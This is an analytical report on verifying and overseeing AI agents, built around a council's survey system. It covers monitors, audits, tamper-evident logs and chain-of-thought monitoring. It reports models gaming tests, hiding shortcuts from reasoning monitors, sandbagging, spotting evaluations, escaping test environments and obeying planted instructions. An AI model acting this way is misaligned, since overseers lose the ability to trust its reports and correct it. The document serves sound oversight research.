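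Some of these rules are still fairly easy to test, namely those where two runs are always enough to expose a violation. A tester can change only the secret, run the system again and compare the results. Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking such a rule amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of two copies running side by side. Testing an AI agent this way takes more than two runs, because it often gives different answers to the same input.

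### The council's five clauses

The table applies these ideas to the council's mandate.

| Clause | What would settle whether the system complied | Could a monitor enforce it by halting the system? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Spending limit | A running total of commitments and payments | Yes |
| (b) Listed sources only | A record of each query and its source | Yes, for queries it can see |
| (c) Monthly report | The date of delivery | No |
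| (d) No attempt to change opinions | A comparison with residents the system did not interview, and evidence of its aim | No |
| (e) Best estimate, unshaded | What the system's own analysis supports | No |

Clause (b) is harder to verify than the table suggests. It forbids using unlisted sources, but a monitor can only block access to them. A system that memorized old census figures in training can use them without making a query.

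Without a date, clause (c) would be a liveness property, since the report could always arrive later. With the date, the council can verify a breach once the first of the month has passed. But a monitor that halts the system at midnight would prevent it from delivering the report at all. To be sure of getting a report, the council needs a fallback, such as a draft due on the 25th and an official who can finish it.

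Clause (d) needs an experiment. The council could pick 2,400 residents at random, let the system interview half of them, and then have a polling firm ask all 2,400 to rate the plan from 0 to 100. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves is

1.96 × 25 × √(2/1,200) ≈ 2 points.

A shift of 13 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found, would be obvious, but a shift of one point would probably go unnoticed. At 10 euros an interview, the polling firm's work would cost 24,000 euros, as much as the survey it was checking.

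Clause (d) forbids the system from trying to change opinion, but even a perfect experiment would measure only its effect on opinion. That would not show whether the system had tried, because a clumsy question can influence people by accident and a deliberate attempt can fail. The council could make the clause easier to verify by limiting the effect instead, for example to three points, but a failed attempt at persuasion would then no longer count as a breach.

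Clause (e) is the hardest to verify. A report of 54 per cent support looks the same whether it is the system's honest estimate or an honest 51 per cent with three points added. Comparing the figure with a later referendum helps little, because honest estimates are often wrong. But the council can test for one kind of shading by giving the system the same survey data many times, sometimes with a note that councillors hope for support and sometimes with a note that they hope for opposition. If the figure follows the note, the system is shading it. A system that always shades the figure in favour of trams would pass this test, and exposing it would take evidence about its reasoning or internal workings.

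### Reference monitors and current tools

In security engineering, a "reference monitor" is a component that checks every attempt to do something a rule might forbid. The program it monitors must not be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

The requirement that the monitor see everything is easy to underestimate. Schneider notes that a ban on sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, and some may be buried deep in the system. A monitor on the council's bank account will miss orders that a polling firm lets the system place on credit. By the time the invoice arrives, the system may already have committed the council to more than the budget. To resist tampering, the monitor should keep its running total where the system can't write to it. A program that adds up orders and compares the total with 50,000 is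 also short enough for an official to read in full. Nobody can verify a large language model that way, which is a reason not to use one in the monitor where a simple rule is enough.

Several groups now build monitors of this kind from written policies. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to read a company's policy and propose rules. An ordinary program then checks the rules against the list of available tools and repairs or discards any rules that can't work. The remaining rules form a gate that decides on each tool call in microseconds without using a language model. The gate relies on what the tools returned and what the user typed, and ignores the agent's claims about either.

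In simulated customer service, the gate cut the share of state-changing tool calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for an airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for a retailer. Part of the airline improvement depends on a strict reading of a rule about customer confirmation. On a looser reading, the agent without a gate broke the policy in 36.8 per cent of these calls. Task success held steady or improved. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which tested small hand-written checks, suggests this is because blocking a wrong change to a database can save a task that the change would have ruined.

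Turning a policy into rules was the weak point. Structural defects affected 37 per cent of the rules the language model proposed for the airline and 13 per cent of those it proposed for the retailer. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the tools that perform authentication.

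A sound rule can also fail to achieve the policy's purpose. In a banking simulation with planted instructions, the gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 runs the agent sent the planted payment to someone the account had paid before, which the policy allowed. The gate also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. The share of ordinary banking tasks completed fell from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent, although with 16 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

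Yu and colleagues' gate controls what an agent does with its tools but not what it says. It could therefore cover the council's first two clauses but not clause (e), which concerns the content of a report that the system is allowed to send.

### Whether safety is undecidable

A more radical objection holds that no checker, however good, could contain a sufficiently capable system. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, base this claim on the theory of computation. Their argument runs as follows:

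1. No algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. A superintelligent system can run any program on any input.
3. Containing the system requires an algorithm that stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise.
4. So nobody can contain a superintelligent system.

No algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will do harm. For any program, we can build a second one that runs the first and then does something harmful, so the second does harm exactly when the first finishes. A perfect harm-checker could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

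The theorem is about all programs, so it doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), draws a parallel with mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every statement. Engineers likewise prove properties of particular programs they have written, including an entire operating system.

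The second premise is meant to close that gap, because if one system can run every program, a proof about the system has to cover them all. CSER replies that engineers could build a highly capable system that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions would make the system useless for problems like epidemics and climate change, but they don't show this. Forecasting an epidemic takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't require running programs that might never stop.

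*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) restates the impossibility for general AI and adds that, in any fixed formal framework, some systems will be safe without being provably safe. That is true, but a developer can choose to build a system that can be proved safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that, although alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models, developers should use architectures that guarantee it, including a guarantee that the system always halts.

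Time limits also make verification possible, but the check can take as long as the limit itself. If a program may run for at most an hour, a checker can run it in isolation for an hour and record what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any early prediction is wrong.

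The third premise requires an overseer to let every harmless action through, which is more than oversight needs. The council can tolerate refusing some harmless actions. Operating systems already accept such refusals with eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the system's core. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. A monitor also doesn't have to predict what a system will do. To enforce the budget, it only has to recognise an order that would exceed it.

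Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that hard cases are rare unless somebody creates them. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6 per cent performed a forbidden operation, and a test run of 128 steps caught all of those. But a capable system could write a hard case on purpose. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was unproven when Pérez-Acle wrote. A cautious gate would reject the program because it has not been proven safe.

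The argument therefore rules out a perfect checker for unrestricted systems, but not proofs about restricted ones. It also treats harm as a labelled operation in the program's code. Real actions carry no such label, which may be the larger difficulty in practice. CSER warns that complex programs can have consequences nobody foresees, even when prediction is possible in principle.

### Guaranteed safe AI

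*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes getting as close to proof as possible by combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Others can check this certificate, which may be a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

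They base their case for this on the weakness of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. They also point out that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the figure fell below 0.4 per cent once engineers had a better theory.

The obvious objection is that a certificate is only as reliable as the world model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues require that model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. A model of orders, invoices and one bank account is enough for the council's budget. For clause (d), the model would have to predict how residents' opinions respond to each possible interview. The council has no such model, and would have little need for the survey if it did.

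Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a model make cautious assumptions where knowledge is lacking. That works for a bridge, where an engineer can assume a heavier load and add steel. But a cautious model of opinion would have to assume that almost any question might sway somebody, so the verifier would reject every questionnaire. Their other suggestion, to use several models and state the uncertainty, is more promising, but the probabilities in the certificate would then depend on the same kind of survey evidence that the approach was meant to improve on.

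The proposal is therefore strongest for software, payments and machinery, where people understand the relevant effects well. Even there, someone has to confirm that the formal specification matches what the principal meant, because a proof inside the model can't establish that.

### What a clean sample shows

Where neither proof nor a gate is available, the council can audit a random sample of actions. Suppose an auditor examines 3,000 actions, chosen independently and at random, and finds no breach. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

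p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If n audits find no breach, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the breach rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean audits, that limit is about 0.1 per cent, which still allows 1,000 breaches in a million actions. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean audits.

Informal statements of such results can sound stronger than they are. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, infer that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. A car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without one, so "probably" here means about 63 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million miles.

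The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the upper bound on the true rate after 3,000 clean audits is 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1. An auditor who understands the work less well than the system does may not know what share of breaches goes unrecognised, and then can't calculate an upper bound.

A sample of past actions supports conclusions about future ones only if conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would invalidate the earlier evidence. The council's system might behave differently in the week before a vote, or after its developer updates the model. The council also collects evidence slowly. Its system completes 200 tasks a month, or 2,400 a year, so even if an audit of every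 task found no violations, the council could conclude only that the following year's violation rate would be below about 0.12 per cent.

For these reasons, sampling suits frequent actions whose mistakes the council can correct. It is a poor safeguard against a single breach that would do lasting damage, such as publishing every respondent's name and answers. A gate should cover any action that could cause such a breach, even if it sometimes blocks legitimate work.

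Random audits may also deter breaches, but they reliably measure how often breaches happen only if the system cannot foresee which actions the auditor will examine. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) proves that auditing a larger share of actions does not fix the measurement if the system can foresee them.

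## Who monitors the system

An audit works only if the auditor both recognises breaches and reports them. The choice of overseer therefore depends on what each candidate knows, what it would lose by reporting a breach, and how it tends to fail.

### The developer and the deploying organisation

The company that built the model knows the most about it. Its staff can examine the training data, switch off the safeguards and read logs that customers never see. The company also has a lot to lose. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If a developer keeps careful records of its incidents, they may be used as evidence against it in such a lawsuit.

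Developers report some breaches themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments. But outsiders learn only what the company noticed and decided to publish, and employees may be afraid to disclose more. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

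The council, which deploys the system, knows the mandate best, including which neighbourhood it promised to leave in peace, but it knows very little about the model. Reporting a breach could mean admitting that it chose the wrong system and had already relied on its figures in a vote. Deploying organisations often name a responsible person who has neither the time nor the power to act. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, recommend settling oversight arrangements before adoption. The organisation should secure access to logs and a right to independent review, and decide who may halt the agent, revoke its passwords or contest its output.

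### Users

The user, here the official who works with the system every day, sees its requests and can refuse them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether users catch overreach better if they write rules in advance. In August 2026, 113 US residents who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

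One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI reviewer let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the group, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first wrote four rules, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information. Each rule was set to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approved each action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
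|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the first group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8 to 32 points. The gap with the AI-reviewer group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

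The rules did little because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, while the first group approved 40 per cent. "Never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions and "allow" rules let 15 through. It isn't clear why the rule-writers approved so much. Some of them joined later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The simulation also put no real money or messages at risk.

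If the user is the principal, approving an action can extend the mandate, so the action may not be a breach. But here the principal is the council. If the system asks to spend another 4,000 euros and the official clicks "allow", the payment still breaks clause (a). The official now shares responsibility for it, so reporting the breach would mean reporting their own mistake.

Experts can miss an agent's mistakes too. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing coding agents on routine work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. That fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only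 when they reviewed the agent's steps. The council could similarly receive a plausible citywide figure based on one typical district.

Reviewing the steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 250 words a minute, reading that record takes about 29 minutes. If each of the council system's 200 monthly tasks produced as much text, the official would need about 97 hours a month to read it.

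Some of the laboratory's checks were much quicker. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so researchers could see at a glance from a plot of their positions whether the analysis was following the right thing. But the plot could still look plausible if a mismatch between two programming languages had shifted every label by one video frame. The fieldwork shows how experts miss errors, but evidence from one laboratory can't establish how often they do. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish for people blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

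### Other AI systems, and degrees of independence

A second AI system could read all 7,230 words in seconds. It has no career to protect, but the people who run it do, and they can change its instructions or ignore its alerts. Because the two systems share a design, the second may also miss whatever the first missed.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor (P), how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system (S), and who could have tampered with the evidence (E).

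| Grade | P: who audits | S: technical base | E: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited party pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that reveal later tampering |
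| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and fixed checks that others can repeat | Records that also reveal fabrication at the source |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, min(P, S, E). A regulator's auditor gets 0 if they use the audited agent's model to read the agent's own account.

The grade for the technical base reflects how often two reviewers miss the same fault. If each misses a share p of faults and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss

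p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults, both will miss the same fault 1 per cent of the time when their errors are independent. When their errors are perfectly correlated, that figure is 10 per cent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Using models from different companies reduces this problem less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth only about two independent votes. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three independent votes.

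The main example is an agent that matches a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts. An internal audit team has a second agent repeat the matching, using the same model family, the same data connections and the provider's logs. The grades are P = 1, S = 0 and E = 1, so the overall grade is 0, the same as if the first agent had certified itself. If a supplier hides an instruction in a note and the first agent obeys it and ignores a mismatch, the second will probably obey it too. An operator who rewrites the logs would also deceive both agents.

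Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how often different audits would catch and report a planted instruction that the first agent had missed. They assume that 90 per cent of the misses of an auditor on the same technical base come from causes it shares with the first agent, and that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds. Under these assumptions, the second agent would catch and report only 5.9 per cent of the missed instructions, and an outside firm using the same model family would catch and report 8.9 per cent. The figure rises to 52 per cent for an internal team with different technology and the strongest evidence, and to 77 per cent for an outside firm with both. These figures are calculated from assumptions, not measured, but they are a good reason to change the technology before changing the auditor.

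The lowest-grade rule is less convincing because it treats a 2 for technology as comparable to a 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that their scale must make such grades comparable and that they haven't proved it does. Reporting all three grades avoids this problem, but none of the grades shows whether the auditor examined the right things.

For clause (a), the council's simple spending monitor already gets a high grade for technical independence, provided it reads the bank's records and not the system's own ledger.

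### Hired auditors

A hired auditor sees only what the client allows, and may lose the client by writing a harsh report. Competition can make this worse. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that without rules for auditors, careless firms will undercut careful ones. The writer stands to benefit from such rules, but the risk is real, because a client who only wants a clean certificate has little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

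*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that build the most advanced models. The levels indicate how much readers can infer from a clean audit.

| Level | Duration | What a clean audit supports | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Standard tests found no glaring problem in one system | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
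| AAL-2 | Months | The company followed its stated practices in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | There were no major undisclosed training runs or false statements | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The company complied even if it was trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

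At AAL-1 the auditor relies largely on what the company says. At AAL-2 it relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and $1 million or more for AAL-2.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible for technical and organisational reasons. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if substantial investment began soon. AAL-3 needs a reliable account of how the company uses its computing power, which would reveal a secret training run, but such accounting is still difficult. It also needs auditors paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 adds proof from the hardware, physical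 tests of chips for tampering, unannounced inspections and probably government involvement.

A clean audit of one product can mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor might examine a well-controlled public model while a riskier internal one goes unchecked. The reverse problem matters more to the council: a clean audit of its supplier would not show whether the council's own system used the forbidden forum.

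### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord calls for four layers of checks: internal controls on models, an internal team to test those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test.

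Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for completing their work.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already chosen evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosafety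 organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one critic said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies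 the accord but falls short of Altman's promise.

These arrangements are better than self-assessment, and Anthropic's terms make it harder to suppress a bad finding. But both companies chose their own evaluators, so neither arrangement reaches grade 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's first scale. The evaluators also have the same problem of volume as the council's official. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

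### Public authorities and affected people

A public authority can have legal powers to demand records and doesn't depend on fees from the company it audits. It may still hesitate to report a breach if it once approved the system or if the government wants to promote the industry. More often it lacks staff who understand the technology. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely on governments alone for expertise and speed. AISI shows that a public body can acquire the expertise and publish a report on one of its own incidents.

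The people affected know things that no log records, such as whether the interviewer seemed to be arguing for the tram. Most residents lose nothing by complaining, though a tenant in council housing may worry about it. However, residents notice only some breaches. They may miss an invented claim, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, and nobody can tell from one interview that the system has added three points to the city's total.

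### Who watches the watcher

If the council hires an auditor to check its system, somebody should check the auditor, and somebody should check that person. The chain has to stop somewhere, so the last overseer goes unchecked. The chain is still useful, because a breach has to get past every overseer in it. If three overseers each miss 20 per cent of breaches independently, together they miss only 0.8 per cent. But if a common cause makes them all miss the same 5 per cent of breaches, adding more overseers with the same weakness won't reduce the share missed below 5 per cent. Even overseers with nothing in common tend to miss the same hard cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance.

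Overseers can also check each other. The council's auditor could review the official's approvals, while the official confirms that the auditor did the tests listed on the invoice. This works best when their interests conflict. All three parties benefit from staying silent about problems if the supplier wants to keep the contract, the official wants to avoid a scandal, and the auditor wants to be hired again.

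Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. It would be a non-profit organisation with government-approved standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which would discourage leniency. Someone would still need to supervise this body, but that is easier than supervising every audit.

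A different answer relies on people outside the chain. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrols", Congress itself checks a sample of an agency's work for violations. With "fire alarms", it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, which take less of its time and effort and direct its attention to violations that somebody cares about, and that critics were wrong to think it had neglected oversight.

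Complaints from outsiders can reveal only the breaches that outsiders notice. Councillors will notice a missing report, and a polling firm will complain about an unpaid bill. Nobody is likely to complain about a skewed estimate or a query to a forbidden source, so the council needs regular checks to find those. AISI, for example, learned of its July incident from its own security monitoring, not from a complaint. Complaints also need to reach someone willing to act on them, so residents' complaints about the survey system should go to someone other than the official who runs it.

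## What evidence the monitor can see

An overseer can judge only the evidence it receives. The council might see only the monthly estimate, or it might also see a record of every query and payment, the reasoning the model wrote as it worked, the activity inside the model's network, or the history of its training. Each of these is usually harder for an outsider to obtain than the one before.

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor and colleagues at AISI examined how long such evidence will stay useful. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. They conclude that current oversight relies on features of today's systems, such as reasoning in readable text, that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. Their ratings cover the period before AI fully automates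 AI research, not systems far beyond human ability. Taylor personally thinks that oversight works fairly well at present, and that people can usually catch a system that deliberately does something bad.

### Outputs

Outputs are what a system delivers, such as the council's monthly figure or a questionnaire. Anyone can check them for late reports or leading questions without the supplier's help. But outputs don't show how the system produced them. An estimate that draws on the forbidden residents' forum looks the same as one that draws only on permitted sources.

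Testers can learn more by varying the inputs, as the council would to catch a shaded figure. But Taylor and colleagues think that evaluation gaming, in which a model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour, already threatens the validity of some audits. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Google's newest model is much more aware of being evaluated, and he finds mixed evidence on how much this affects its results.

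Outputs are also poor evidence of whether a system is holding back. UK AISI studied this with a game between two teams. One team trained five models, some to underperform on evaluations and others to serve as decoys, and the other team tried ten methods of telling them apart. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that prompting did not reliably bring out hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't holding back, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was.

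### Records of actions

A record of actions can show a query to a forbidden source, a payment order that the bank refused, or a budget overrun spread across eleven orders. Taylor and colleagues regard monitoring actions as a minimum for oversight, useful mainly where a harmful action is obviously incriminating, as a query to the housing register is and putting twenty neutral questions in a particular order is not.

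Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

1. Action recoverability. The record includes every relevant action, with enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that reads "database query" and omits the query fails this condition.
2. Lifecycle coverage. The record includes the stages around an action, such as failed attempts, retries and approvals. If a gate blocks a questionnaire and the system rewords it until a version passes, the auditor needs to see the earlier versions.
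3. Policy checkability. The record contains the facts on which each rule depends.
4. Responsibility attribution. An auditor can trace an action back to whoever caused it, for example from the office assistant that searched the housing register to the survey system that asked it to.
5. Evidence integrity. Nobody can alter the record without leaving a trace.

Nian and colleagues call a verdict "undecidable", rather than "comply" or "violate", when the record lacks a necessary fact. They prove that if no relevant entry contains a field that the rule requires, the auditor can't decide whether the system complied, however many events the log holds. The council's log lacks a source column, so adding one would help more than adding a million entries. Until then, an auditor should report clause (b) as undecidable rather than honoured.

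Integrity matters most, because the other four conditions are useless if someone has rewritten the record. Nian and colleagues grade it from 0 to 3. At level 0, entries can change without detection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry is linked to the previous one by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so changing one entry breaks all the later links. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

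Even a chain of hashes offers little protection if the AI system controls the whole file, because it could change an entry and recompute every later hash. The council needs to keep the latest hash, or the key that signs the entries, where the system can't reach it.

A clean log is much stronger evidence of compliance if the system cannot edit it. Suppose the council thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its system used a forbidden source last month. If the log is secure and would expose 95 per cent of such breaches, a clean log reduces that chance to about 0.6 per cent. If the system can edit the log and would leave it clean after 90 per cent of breaches, a clean log reduces the chance only to about 9 per cent.

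Avoiding delay is a weak reason for keeping an insecure record. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records in this way.

A secure record can still leave out part of what agents do. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards.

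Future systems may also be harder to record in a form people can read. Today's systems store memories and exchange messages as text. Taylor and colleagues warn that later ones might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) between sessions. The council could then hold a complete and secure log of a conversation between two systems without knowing what they had agreed.

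### Written reasoning

Before acting, most leading models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought. Taylor and colleagues consider it the most informative evidence available to monitors today. It can reveal an intention, which a record of actions seldom does. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), models that were about to cheat on coding tasks often wrote down their plans, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and a second model that read the reasoning could flag them. Written reasoning is therefore especially useful for the council's clauses (d) and (e), which depend on what the system was trying to do.

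A model can misbehave without writing down a decision to do so. In most sessions where GPT-6 Astra worked badly on safety research, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, according to an OpenAI statement that thezvi quotes.

Training can also make a model's reasoning unreliable as evidence. Suppose training rewards a model for passing a test and penalises it whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it, but only the second is sure to keep the reward that the shortcut earns. When OpenAI tested such a penalty in 2025, most of the misbehaviour continued, and the models learned to leave their intentions out of their reasoning.

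Google later got a similar result when a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the penalty and more than one in three afterwards. It would also have raised fewer alerts, which the developer could easily have mistaken for progress. To notice the problem, a developer has to count shortcuts in some other way, for instance from the model's actions.

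Google's safety report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, says the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Other training pressures can still make a model's reasoning harder to read. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* proposes a way to identify rewards that conflict with readable reasoning. In one task, a model had to keep track of coin flips, and a penalty on length pushed it into abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was working out, even though it wasn't penalised for mentioning anything.

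Developers who see alarming reasoning may respond by training the model on examples that look better. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes Apollo Research's argument that each correction may be reasonable, but enough of them together are hard to distinguish from training against the reasoning itself.

Models may also be able to disguise their reasoning without any such training. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities in which 13 models were told how to reason, for example to avoid particular words. They followed these instructions in only 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases. However, those models are now old, and following an instruction about style is different from evading a monitor. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Google's results, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of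 its reasoning when it has a motive to, although it then performs worse on hard tasks.

That loss of performance still offers some protection, since a breach that takes long planning is harder to carry out without writing the plan down. But developers are preparing for this protection to disappear. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says the company's safety researchers expect to rely next on AI control, methods meant to limit the damage a system can do even if its aims are bad.

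### Internal activity

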